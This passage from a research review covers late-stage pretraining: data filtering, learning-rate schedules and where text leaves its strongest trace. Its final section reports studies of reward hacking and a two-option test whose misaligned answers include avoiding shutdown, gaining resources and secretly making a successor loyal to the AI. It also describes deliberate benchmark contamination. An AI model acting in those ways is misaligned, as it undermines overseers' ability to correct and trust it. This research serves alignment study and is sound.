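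Walsh and colleagues applied two such classifiers to the web pages they had already used to pretrain their model. The first identifies text that resembles good explanations. Its positive examples came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from a collection of instructions with answers, and its negative examples were random web pages. The second was trained on more than 400,000 pages graded by Llama 3 70B, and scores each page from 0 to 5 for academic subject matter and polish. The team kept pages that passed the first classifier and scored at least 2 on the second, which left 20.3% of the web text.

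They also tried a minimum score of 3, which left 5.8%. On a set of multiple-choice benchmarks, the model averaged 73.5 with this stricter filter and 75.2 with the looser one. Each figure comes from one run, but the difference suggests that a filter can be so strict that it removes useful text.

A page that scores well enough to qualify still has to be sampled, and the late mix for the model with 7 billion weights used only 3.2% of the qualifying web text. Multiplying that by the share of pretraining web text that qualified shows that the model read about 0.7% of its pretraining web text a second time at the end of the run. For the 300-billion-token mix, the figure was about 4%.

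Trillion Labs filtered its data more strictly near the end of the run. During the first 90%, it kept the best 80% of English documents and the best 50% in other languages. For the last 10%, it kept only the best 20% of English documents and the best 10% in other languages, and it tripled the amount of non-English text. Qwen-72B, a large open model, graded one million documents per language, and a smaller model then learned to predict the grades.

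The smaller model only roughly imitated Qwen's grading. Its F1 score was 0.734 at separating documents above and below a grade of 3. F1 combines the share of the model's picks that were right with the share of good documents it found, and a perfect classifier scores 1. So even if Qwen's grades were sound, the smaller model misclassified a fair number of documents.

A page's genre probably affects its chance of being used late in training at least as much as its quality does. A clear explanation of photosynthesis fits the criteria of both OLMo 2 classifiers. A personal essay, a story or an argument about local politics may be just as well written and still score low because it isn't academic or explanatory.

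### What developers gained

Walsh and colleagues report that late training raised OLMo 2's average score on ten benchmarks by 11.8 points for the model with 1 billion weights, 9.9 for 7 billion, 9.4 for 13 billion and 7.0 for 32 billion. School maths improved most, with the GSM8K score rising from 24.1 to 67.5 for the model with 7 billion weights and from 56.2 to 78.8 for the one with 32 billion. The largest model had less room to improve because it was already the best before late training began.

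The late stage changes both the learning rate and the text, so some of these gains may have little to do with the selection. To separate the two effects, the OLMo 2 team trained the 7-billion-weight model on 50 billion more tokens of its ordinary pretraining mix while lowering the learning rate to zero, and compared the result with a run on a selected mix.

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the average rose from 69.6 to 74.0 with the ordinary mix and to 75.7 with the selected one, so roughly 70% of the gain needed no selected text. On school maths, the ordinary mix lowered the score from 28.5 to 27.0, while the selected mix raised it to 46.5. Selected text seems to matter most for skills the model learned poorly from the pretraining mix.

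Meta's best-known result comes from an experiment, not from the training of the released Llama 3 models, whose late mix excluded the training sets of common benchmarks. The team added the training questions of two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, to the late mix of a model with 8 billion weights. The model's performance on the validation questions improved by 24.0% for GSM8K and 6.4% for MATH. The same experiment on the model with 405 billion weights gave negligible improvements. Meta's team concludes that the larger model was already good enough at reasoning and at learning from examples in its prompt. The next section compares that explanation with others.

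Glorioso and colleagues found that their late stage significantly improved some scores and had little effect on others. The model's loss on its original pretraining text also fell, though by less than MiniCPM's developers had reported.

The largest gains come from *PRISM* (2026), a study of this stage by Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues. They trained existing open models with 3 billion to 24 billion weights on about 27 billion tokens of maths, code, science and general web text. Strictly, this is continued pretraining, since the models' original runs were over. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards correct answers. Together, the two steps raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Reinforcement learning without the extra text was much less effective.

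IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, an article on the same study, reports results on a set of 500 competition maths problems. IBM's Granite model went from 16.9% correct to 75.5% after the extra text, and to 79.5% after reinforcement learning. Its typical answer grew from 120 tokens to over 2,000 because the model had learned to write out its working. Nvidia's Nemotron-H model started at 66.6%, fell to 61.6% after the extra text, and rose to 83.0% after reinforcement learning. A model that already does well on a subject may gain little from more text about it, at least at first.

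Some of these gains may come from familiarity with the test's format, since late mixes often contain question-and-answer text. Ostapenko and colleagues took Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine and added questions in the style of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Training on them greatly improved the model's scores on medical questions when it had to choose a lettered option or write out an answer. When the team instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer, they saw no visible improvement. The articles had evidently taught the model how the test worked but little about medicine.

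### What the late stage can cost

A short period of training on maths and code can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. The standard protection is replay, which mixes earlier kinds of training text in with the new material. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues credit the general web text in their mix with preserving general ability. This protection matters because the training changes so much of the model. According to IBM Research, it altered more than 90% of a model's weights, compared with about 5% for reinforcement learning. *PRISM* leaves open whether its results hold for models with more than 70 billion weights, or for subjects such as other languages and tool use.

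The OLMo 2 trials show a small version of the trade-off. Training on a mixture with about one-third maths gave the better school maths score, while training on a more diluted mixture gave the better MMLU score, 60.9 against 60.1. The diluted mixture was also three times as long, so the extra general text may have helped as much as the lower share of maths.

Loopie is the most interesting case because its recipe uses so little original web text. Gao and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and another general benchmark kept improving through the 2 trillion tokens of instruction text that followed the late mix. They suggest that very large batches of about 128 million tokens prevented the loss of general knowledge that usually comes with this kind of training. But MMLU is a doubtful test of this because the late mix had already included questions in MMLU's style. Multiple-choice scores also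 don't show whether a model still writes or understands ordinary prose as well as before.

Benchmark questions can also enter the late mix, accidentally or deliberately. Walsh and colleagues included GSM8K's official training questions in theirs, along with nearly 8,000 synthetic versions with different numbers. They checked their decisions against 200 of the 1,319 test questions and kept the other 1,119 for the final score. They also removed instruction data that overlapped with questions from their test suite. These choices put no test questions into the training text, but the model was still trained on problems that follow the same pattern, so its GSM8K score probably overstates how well it handles other maths problems.

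Leaked test questions would do more harm late in the run than early on. The 7-billion-weight OLMo model that Bordt and colleagues tested took 25,000 steps to lose most of its gain from leaked questions. The late stage of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model lasts only about 12,000 steps, with a falling learning rate, so the gain from a question leaked then has less than half that time to fade.

Quality filters may make test questions more likely to leak into training data. A page that reprints exam questions with worked answers looks educational, and many classifiers give high scores to educational pages. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English–French models with up to 24 billion weights, studies how such filters affect contamination. It also describes Gaperon-Garlic, a version deliberately contaminated late in training, and uses game theory to model the problem. The experiment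 treats contamination as something a developer might choose, since adding test questions at the end of a run lets a developer publish a higher score without having built a better model.

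## Where in the run a document leaves the strongest trace

In many schedules, the learning rate falls close to zero by the end of a run. In these runs, a document leaves its strongest trace earlier, while the rate is still high enough for the document to change the weights but too little training remains to undo the change. How much earlier depends on the schedule. If developers save their best text for the end of such a run, the model forgets little of it because little training follows, but the text hardly changes the weights in the first place.

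### The training re-evaluation curve

Bergsma and colleagues locate the strongest trace with the training re-evaluation curve (TREC), which plots a finished model's loss on each of its training batches. Every batch comes from the same shuffled mix of text, and the team averages neighbouring batches, so differences along the curve should come from position rather than the difficulty of the text. If a model retained all its training text equally well, the curve would be flat. Real curves start high, because the finished model predicts early batches about as well as text it has never seen, and later dip into a valley, whose lowest point marks the text the model retained best.

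The team hypothesized that scarce, valuable text also does the most good there. To test this, they trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens each. Of these, 45 billion came from a general mix of mostly web text with no GitHub code, and 5 billion came from a mix that was 30% GitHub code. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, putting the code-heavy block in a different tenth of the run each time. They then measured each model's loss on unseen text from the code-heavy mix.

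Under all three learning-rate schedules tested, the best place for the code was the tenth of the run where the TREC was lowest. One schedule waited until 70% of the way through the run and then cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak. Another lowered it linearly to a tenth of the peak, and the third lowered it linearly to zero.

The most surprising result came from the abrupt cut. The model's loss on new text fell quickly after the cut, and the TREC rose at the same point, but the code helped most before it. A developer who looked only at the ordinary loss curve would have saved the code for the low-rate phase, where it helped less.

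Under linear decay to zero, the last tenth of the run was the best of the ten positions, even though the curve turned back up at the very end. Bergsma and colleagues expect that a block smaller than a tenth of the run would do best slightly before the final steps.

All thirty models had a lower loss on code than a model trained on no code-heavy text. But only the best position under each schedule beat mixing the same code evenly through the whole run. A developer who guesses the position wrong may therefore do worse than one who shuffles the valuable text in with everything else.

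The same models' loss on general text rose most when the code block replaced general text at the bottom of the valley, so this position matters for whichever text the model reads there.

### Predicting the curve

A developer can measure a TREC only after training the model, which is too late to rearrange the text. Bergsma and colleagues therefore looked for a way to predict it. They found that, for a given type of schedule, its shape depends mainly on one number:

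τ = 1 / (peak learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

The timescale of weight decay as a fraction of the run is called τ. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size had the same effect on the shape of the curve if it changed τ by the same amount. Longer timescales moved the valley earlier. When τ matched, a model with 3.3 billion weights had a curve of the same shape as one with 111 million, although its training took about a thousand times as much computation.

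To handle schedules of any shape, the team uses this formula:

predicted TREC(t) = 1 − c(t)^p × t^m

Here t is the position in the run, from 0 to 1, and a predicted value of 1 means that the batch left no trace. The term c(t) measures how much the update at position t contributes to the finished weights, according to the weighted sum used to explain weight decay. It equals the learning rate at t multiplied by the fraction of the update that remains after later weight decay, scaled so that its highest value is 1.

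The term t^m represents drift. It is small at early positions because the weights still have a long way to move after them. With m = 3, for instance, it is 0.001 at position 0.1 and 0.73 at position 0.9. With a larger m, a batch has to come later to leave a trace.

The team fixed p at 0.5 because changing it made little difference to the shape. The best value of m followed a power law in τ and the number of training tokens per weight. They fitted that law on models with 111 million weights, but the predicted and measured curves still had a correlation of about 0.98 at sizes up to 3.3 billion weights.

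#### A worked example

Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero, with no warmup, and the product of the initial learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps is 3. For example, this is the product for a run of 100,000 steps with an initial learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1.

At position t, the learning rate is 1 − t of its initial value. The sum of all the later rates is (1 − t)²/2 of what it would be for a whole run at the initial rate. The surviving share of an update is therefore e^(−1.5(1 − t)²), and

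c(t) is proportional to (1 − t) × e^(−1.5(1 − t)²)

The value of c(t) is largest where 3(1 − t)² = 1, which gives t = 0.42. If weight decay were the only cause of forgetting, documents would leave the strongest trace before the middle of the run. With p = 0.5 and an illustrative m of 3, the predicted trace is √c(t) × t³, which is largest at about t = 0.86.

| Position | Learning rate, share of initial value | Share of the update that survives | c(t), share of its maximum | Predicted trace, share of its maximum |
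| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 75% | 43% | 92% | 4% |
| 0.42 | 58% | 60% | 100% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 69% | 98% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 91% | 65% | 86% |
| 0.86 | 14% | 97% | 39% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 5% | about 100% | 14% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 1% | about 100% | 3% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the predicted trace is more than 80% of its maximum anywhere from position 0.75 to 0.95. After the peak, it falls below half its maximum only in the last 2% or so of the run. The peak's position depends on m, and would be 0.72 with m = 1 and 0.92 with m = 6.

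#### Limits of the prediction

The formula predicts the shape of a curve but not its depth, so you can use it to rank positions within one run but not to estimate how much a document will matter. Bergsma and colleagues derived it for AdamW and think it should carry over to other training algorithms that use weight decay, but they didn't test this. Their models had at most 3.9 billion weights and trained on at least 20 tokens per weight, and the valuable text was always code or maths.

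Comparing TRECs across learning rate schedules is also unreliable. When the learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak, placing the code in the last tenth of the run gave a higher TREC but a lower loss on new code than many of the placements under decay to zero. The team suggests that a model can lower its loss on training text either by memorizing the text or by learning patterns that also help with new text. A TREC doesn't distinguish between the two, so a low point shows that the model retained something about the text from that position, but not what it retained.

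### Published recipes and the predicted valley

Meta thought that maths questions late in pretraining barely improved Llama 3 405B because the model was already good enough. Bergsma and colleagues instead attribute this to the learning rate schedule, since Meta lowered the model's learning rate from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero over about three steps.

AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate in most steps. Three steps at those rates could move a weight by about 0.0000016 in total, while a single step at 0.0003 could move it nearly 200 times as far. If Meta ran the experiment this way, the larger model could hardly have learned anything from the questions, however useful they were.

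The schedule explanation assumes that Meta tested the maths questions on the same schedule as the released model, and that its doubtful figure of 40 million late tokens is correct. If Meta meant 40 billion, the stage had about 2,500 steps, with learning rates adding up to 0.001, about the same as three steps at 0.0003. The schedule could still explain a weak result, though less convincingly. Meta's explanation may also be partly right, since a model that already solves most of the problems has less to gain. Telling the two explanations apart would take another experiment on a model of that size, with a longer stage and a higher learning rate.

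Bergsma and colleagues also compared their predicted curves with two other recipes. They report that Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues, in *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024), tried switching to a better mix of text at several points and got the best results when the better mix took up the last 40% of the run. The predicted valley for that schedule covers about the same stretch. For the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights, the predicted valley is much narrower and falls within the last 5.7% of the run, where the developers put their late mix.

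The first comparison is the stronger evidence because Feng and colleagues tried other starting points, whereas the OLMo 2 figure is just the length that the developers chose. Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain a model in either case to test whether their predicted position was the best one.

The researchers tested their approach on the 3.9-billion-parameter checkpoint from their drift experiment. They trained it on 18 billion more tokens, including a 1.3-billion-token block with extra maths, and lowered the learning rate to zero a second time. At all three peak learning rates they tried, loss on unseen maths pages was lower when the block came halfway through the extra training than when it came at the end.

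The differences were small, since the block made up only 0.14% of the training text. When the peak rate was too high, the extra training left the model worse at maths than before, even with the block in the better place. Putting the same block at about position 0.97 in the original run worked as well as the best version of the extra training, without additional tokens or tuning.

### How decay can waste the best text

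A developer can also leave the best text at the end and change the learning rate schedule. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens sorted from lowest to highest quality, an ordering called a curriculum. With a constant learning rate, the sorted text gave much better results than shuffled text. Under standard decaying schedules, the advantage shrank because the model reached the best text as the learning rate was falling.

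Luo and colleagues found two remedies. One was to lower the learning rate only moderately, and the other was to drop the decay and average the weights of the last few checkpoints. A high learning rate leaves the weights jumping around good values, and averaging several checkpoints cancels some of those jumps, as decay does. Using both remedies, they raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random shuffling with the same text. The gain was modest, but it required no further filtering or rewriting.

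*Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a low-budget model trained on consumer graphics cards, uses a similar method. The developers sort text by quality within each source and keep the proportions of the sources constant, so the subject matter doesn't drift as the quality rises. After the scheduled learning-rate decay, they return to a late checkpoint, continue training from it at a constant rate and average six checkpoints.

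*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, separated the effect of the learning-rate schedule from that of the text more directly. The team trained four models, two with a cosine schedule and two with warmup-stable-decay (WSD). In one model of each pair, they raised the share of books, papers and other curated text during the last 10% of the run, which for WSD was also the decay phase.

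The WSD run with extra curated text had the best average score on six benchmarks, 38.10. Under the cosine schedule, the extra curated text lowered the score. Li and colleagues conjecture that a model needs time to adapt to a new mix, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. About 90% of the way through a run, a typical cosine schedule has fallen to 12% of its peak rate, while WSD is still at its full rate. The drop under cosine was small, though, and the team plans further experiments to test the conjecture.

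The main model, with 1.9 billion weights, trained at the peak learning rate until position 0.86, after which the rate fell to 1% of the peak over 400 billion tokens. The model's scores kept improving throughout the decay. In a separate test, two versions continued training from the same checkpoint for 50,000 steps each. The only difference was that instruction data replaced 7% of the text in one version.

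The 7% of instruction data, about 14 billion tokens at 4 million tokens per step, raised the MMLU score from 43.75 to 51.21 and the GSM8K score from 12.81 to 28.89. The score on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 63.21 to 57.80. A small amount of text can evidently have a large effect during the decay if the learning rate is still well above zero, although much of the improvement on MMLU and GSM8K may reflect familiarity with the format of the tests.

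Kotha and Liang (2026) report the largest effect of schedule length in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, mostly generic web text. Only 4 million distinct tokens came from a target subject (maths, code or instructions). They compared methods by data efficiency, which is how many times as much target text one method would need to match another's loss on the target subject.

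For maths, lowering the learning rate over only the last 10% of the run was 28.47 times as data-efficient as lowering it over the whole run. This is probably mostly because the learning rate was higher when the model read the maths. With a linear decay to zero over the whole run, text in the last 1% gets an average of 0.5% of the peak rate. If the decay starts 90% of the way through, the same text gets 5%. The best decay length was between 5% and 10% of the run.

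Loss usually improves slowly as a model gets more text, so a moderate improvement in loss can match the effect of many times as much text. This makes the multiple less dramatic than it sounds. The models were also too small to score above chance on benchmarks, so the team relied on loss. Still, Kotha and Liang sensibly ask developers to release the checkpoint from just before the decay, because it is a better starting point for further training than the finished model. Li and colleagues released that checkpoint for their own model.

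### Setting the text and the learning rate together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs that vary both at once. Its main model has 630 million weights. The team pretrained it on 200 billion tokens of web text and then continued for another 21 billion, of which a fixed share was selected maths text. They varied how concentrated the maths was. It could fill a short final phase by itself, or it could make up a smaller share of a longer one. Because the amount of maths was fixed, the concentration determined when it first appeared:

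start of the maths = 1 − (share of maths in the whole stage ÷ share of maths in the final mix)

If maths is 10% of the stage and all of it goes in a final block, a block of pure maths starts 90% of the way through the stage, a block that is half maths starts at 80%, and a block that is one-fifth maths starts at 50%.

When the learning rate fell throughout the stage, spreading the maths out gave a lower loss on unseen maths than saving it all for the end. With a constant rate, saving it all for the end was best. This held for three different amounts of maths, and for a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion weights, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

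If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the model reads pure maths in the last tenth of the stage at an average of 5% of the initial rate. If the maths is instead mixed with other data from the halfway point on, the average is 25%. Under a constant rate, starting the maths earlier has no such benefit and leaves more training after it.

The team then looked for the best time to start decaying the learning rate. In all 19 sweeps, this was well after the maths first appeared, with the decay taking up the last 10% to 40% of the time between the first maths and the end of training. For the 630-million-weight model with a sudden switch to maths, it took up 40%, so if pure maths starts at position 0.9 of the stage, the learning rate should stay at its peak until 0.96. Replacing the maths text with code didn't change the best timing for the mixture-of-experts model.

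The model's final loss on ordinary web text rose as the share of maths in the last phase went up, whether the learning rate was constant or decaying.

The same work includes a theoretical model in which plain gradient descent minimizes quadratic losses for two kinds of text that share some features. In this model, saving all the selected text for the end is optimal under a constant learning rate, but may not be under a strong linear decay. With some further assumptions and long enough training, the best order is web text alone, then a mixture, then selected text alone. This explains why the learning-rate schedule can reverse the result, but a quadratic loss is too simple for developers to use in choosing actual positions.

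Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, approach the problem through batch size. A smaller batch has a similar effect to a higher learning rate, because the model takes more steps on the same amount of text. In their theory, the model's error at the end of a run of length T is roughly

T^(−s) + η × the sum over the run of [K(T − t) × noise(t) ÷ batch size(t)]

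The first term is what the model hasn't yet learned, and s measures how easy the task is. The second is the error due to noisy text, where η is the learning rate and K is the influence that noise from time t still has at the end of training. The noise fades because later training averages it away. In one simulated case, noise added 8 units of time before the end has 1/27 the effect of noise added at the end. Clean text therefore helps most at the end, if the batch size is constant.

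Raising the batch size toward the end of training reduces late noise, because each step averages over more text. Zhu and colleagues show that under one such schedule, the position of the clean text makes no difference. Their theory covers linear regression with a constant learning rate and treats poor text as text with random errors. Position probably still makes some difference in a real language model, where poor text can also be repetitive or about the wrong things.

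One practical recipe cuts the batch size when the good text arrives, holds it there, and raises it again at the end. In a test on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, about 2.4 billion of them active at a time, the average score after 108 billion tokens of mid-training was 1.70 points higher than with WSD and 2.98 higher than with cosine decay. A smaller batch also gives each document a larger share of the step, so the recipe should strengthen the effect of each document in the late mix.

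### Where the results disagree about the end

The schedule accounts for most of the disagreement about placing text last, but two conflicts remain.

Kotha and Liang lowered the learning rate only over the last 10% of the run, and still found that saving all the target text for the end was the worst option they tried for maths and instructions. Replaying generic text in the last stage made the target text 1.85 times as effective for maths and 2.06 times for instructions. Also moving some of the target text into the main part of the run raised these figures to 2.49 and 4.80. By contrast, the October study of joint schedules found that training only on maths at the end was the best option when the learning rate didn't start to fall until the maths began.

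The likely reason is that Kotha and Liang had very little target text. One pass over it took up 0.1% of the run, so even after many repeats it would have arrived when the decay was nearly over. The effect seems to depend on whether the decay starts before or after the selected text, not on the decay's length as a share of the run. Repetition may also play a part, since Kotha and Liang found that repeating the target text too many times raised the loss on unseen text of the same kind. Mixing in other text might reduce this problem.

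The other conflict concerns learning rates that fall throughout training. Bergsma and colleagues found that the last tenth of the run was the best place for their code block under linear decay to zero, while the October study found that spreading the selected text over a longer final stretch was better. These results are compatible because Bergsma and colleagues tested the code only as a solid block in each tenth of the run and as an even mix over the whole run. They didn't try spreading it over a stretch such as the last third.

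The effect of placing a block of documents at the end of a run also depends on the block's size. If the learning rate decays linearly to zero over the whole run, the last tenth of training gets an average of 5% of the peak rate, while the last 0.1% gets an average of 0.05%. A developer can still get a good result by putting a large late mix at the end of such a run, since most of it arrives before the rate becomes negligible, but this probably won't work for a small block.

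The studies also measured success differently. Kotha and Liang, Bergsma and colleagues, and the October study mainly used loss on new text of the selected kind, which favours whichever position most improves the model on that subject. Luo and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues used benchmark averages, so a decline in general ability could offset part of a gain in one subject. Since concentrating the maths raised the loss on web text, a developer who wants a good general model may prefer to spread the maths out more than the maths loss alone would suggest.

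### Early positions and sorted text

The TREC result suggests that the start of a run is the weakest position, but another method gives a different result. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates each example's influence on the finished model with data value embeddings, which account for the order of the training data. Bergsma and colleagues summarize its findings as a high-impact phase during warmup, then a "low-impact basin", and then a gradual rise in impact.

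The rise late in training fits the other evidence in this section, but the early high-impact phase doesn't fit the TREC, in which the earliest batches are about as hard for the finished model as new text. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that specific early batches have minimal influence on the final weights, and they suggest using the TREC as a simple check on more complicated influence estimates.

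Both methods may be right, because they measure different things. The TREC shows whether a model predicts a batch better for having trained on it. Influence estimates are meant to measure how training on an example changes the finished model's behavior, which can include its performance on other text. An early batch could therefore affect the finished model by slightly changing the course of training, even if the model later forgot everything specific to that batch.

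Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested the effect of order by sorting the text across the whole run. They trained models with between 14 million and 1 billion weights on the same 300 billion tokens, changing only their order. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by the age at which people usually learn its words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. They tested the model with 1 billion weights only on the random order and the verb order.

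In the smaller models, the sorted orders made training more stable and could preserve accuracy on some tests until later in the run. Reversing the verb order lost much of the accuracy gain, so the direction of sorting mattered. At 410 million weights, the differences in stability were smaller. Elgaar and Amiri describe earlier results on ordering as mixed, with some studies reporting gains and others finding little effect at larger scale.

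Their sorting changed the mix of subjects over the run as well as the difficulty. The word-frequency order, for example, put more code and question-and-answer pages early and more general web pages late. All the orders used the same learning-rate schedule, so the experiment can't show whether a different schedule would have made sorting more useful, as Luo and colleagues found for text sorted by quality.

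In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues compared a wider range of orderings, training over 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens. They used six measures of difficulty and three ways of ordering the text: a plain easy-to-hard order, a version that controls how quickly harder text comes in, and one that interleaves easier and harder text throughout the run. Interleaving spreads hard text across many points in training, and so across many learning rates, whereas a strict easy-to-hard order leaves all the hardest text for the end.

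## Late training text about AI and the finished model's behaviour

Most of the evidence on position concerns what a model can predict, recite or solve. Position might affect a model's dispositions, its tendencies to choose one kind of action over another, differently. A disposition doesn't depend on remembering any particular sentence, and thousands of differently worded documents can push it the same way. Researchers have mostly tested this with text about AI, because a model that learns from its training text how AI systems behave may behave the same way once a developer turns it into an assistant.

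In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The models then did this more or less often, depending on the documents. The team describes the work as preliminary, but it suggests that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues ran a larger test and also varied when during training the model read the text.

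### A test with two options

Tice and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions based on essays, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions, an aligned one that fits what the AI's developers intend and a misaligned one. The misaligned action is tempting because it would help with almost any goal, for example by letting the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' published goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

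The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned of two actions, so random guessing gives 50%. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so the team averaged over eight versions of each prompt, with the options in both orders.

For each of 2,671 questions, the team had other language models write thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The AIs acted well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The documents were news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and plot summaries. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the training text.

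The team added these documents at three places in the run:

- *Throughout.* The model read 5 billion tokens of them during pretraining and another 500 million during mid-training, about 1% of the text in each stage.
- *Mid-training only.* The model read just the 500 million tokens in mid-training, which begins at position 0.91.
- *Final stage only.* After mid-training had finished, the team continued pretraining on 500 million tokens of the documents mixed with 500 million tokens of replay. They raised the learning rate to 0.000225 again and lowered it to zero.

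Tice and colleagues describe the last option as the final 1% of training. Their table of settings lists it as 1 billion tokens after 550 billion, which is about 240 steps and closer to 0.2% of training.

### Results by stage

The table gives misalignment rates on the questions that had matching documents. The "after" columns give the rates for the same models after post-training, tested without a system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before a conversation).

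| Where the added text went | Added tokens | Good behaviour, before | Good behaviour, after | Bad behaviour, before | Bad behaviour, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

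Before post-training, later text changed behaviour more, whether it made behaviour better or worse. Text about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9% when the model read it throughout the run, and to under 1% when the model read it only at the end. On the textbook questions, the rate also fell as the text came later, from 5.9% to 4.3% to 0.6%, compared with 39.6% for the model with no added text. The effect therefore reached situations that the documents hadn't covered, although the textbook questions had the same two-option format.

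The fairest comparison of positions is between mid-training and the final stage. Both models read the same number of tokens from the same set of documents, and in both stages the learning rate fell from 0.000225 to zero along a cosine. The sum over all steps of the learning rate times the documents' share of the batch was also almost exactly the same. But the documents made up half of each batch in the final stage and only about 1% in mid-training, where most of them were also followed by billions of tokens about other things. The stronger effect of the final stage therefore fits the fading found in the insertion experiments, but the experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of concentration.

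The "throughout" models read the same amount of added text in mid-training as the "mid-training only" models, plus ten times as much during pretraining. No model read the documents only early in the run, so the experiment can't show the lasting effect of early documents by themselves, only what earlier exposure adds to late exposure. Before post-training, the "throughout" models were less affected than the "mid-training only" models, whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. Perhaps a model that has already trained on billions of tokens of such documents predicts new ones well, so they change its weights less.

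That wouldn't explain why the model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AIs became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, although the share of such text in its training mix hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their setup and have no clear explanation. They also found that misalignment rates usually settled early in mid-training, so less text might have worked as well.

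In other runs, the team replaced the documents with fiction during mid-training. One set consisted of public-domain stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. At about 880 million tokens, this set was larger than the original documents but reduced misalignment much less. The team suggests that much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may not be able to apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes choices. The original documents also resembled the test questions more closely.

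### After post-training

Post-training made the model with no added text less misaligned, but it made all three models trained on good examples more misaligned. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to a mismatch between their safety data and the test. The data mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the test covered deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

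Before post-training, the final-stage version had a 43.8-point advantage over the model with no added text, and it kept 45% of that advantage afterwards. The version with text throughout kept 61% of a smaller advantage, and the mid-training version kept only 28%. The extra text during pretraining made no useful difference before post-training, but it may have helped the effect survive post-training. The final-stage version still finished within 2 points of the version with text throughout (15.2% compared with 13.2%) after training on one-eleventh as many synthetic tokens.

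The 2-point gap is too small to settle which placement is better. It is about the size of the uncertainty from prompt wording alone, and the team trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between random seeds. When they told the models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the two versions had nearly identical results, at 9.3% and 9.4%.

The team also repeated the experiment on models trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Without a system prompt, the final-stage version did best this time, at 11.9% compared with 15.6% for the version given the text throughout training. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the throughout version did best, at 7.3% compared with 12.4% for the final-stage version. The mid-training version came last in all four comparisons, though once by only 0.2 points.

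Text about badly behaved AIs had opposite effects depending on when it appeared in pretraining. Models trained on it only late remained more misaligned after post-training than the model with no added text. The model trained on it throughout ended up less misaligned, at 26.9% compared with 34.9%. Tice and colleagues suggest, based on earlier work, that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

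The models were small, and choosing between two described actions is much simpler than acting over a long task. The team says its tests measure propensities, not what a model would actually do. Average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 points in the models trained on good examples, and fell most in the version that had the text throughout training.

Other papers don't always describe the timing result accurately. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, write that Tice and colleagues found text near the end of training "somewhat less effective", and infer that their own late-training results may understate the effect of text mixed throughout pretraining. The quoted description is fair for the mid-training version after post-training. It is wrong for the models before post-training, where later text had more effect, and doubtful for the final-stage version, which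 nearly matched text mixed throughout pretraining.

Tice and colleagues' summary that mid-training alone captures most of the benefit also depends on the test. After post-training, including the text only in mid-training achieved 49% of the reduction from including it throughout in tests without a system prompt, and 81% in tests with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt.

### Starting earlier or later in pretraining

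Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, began safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. The interventions included removing or rephrasing harmful text. They kept the data sources and the interventions the same across the three starting points.

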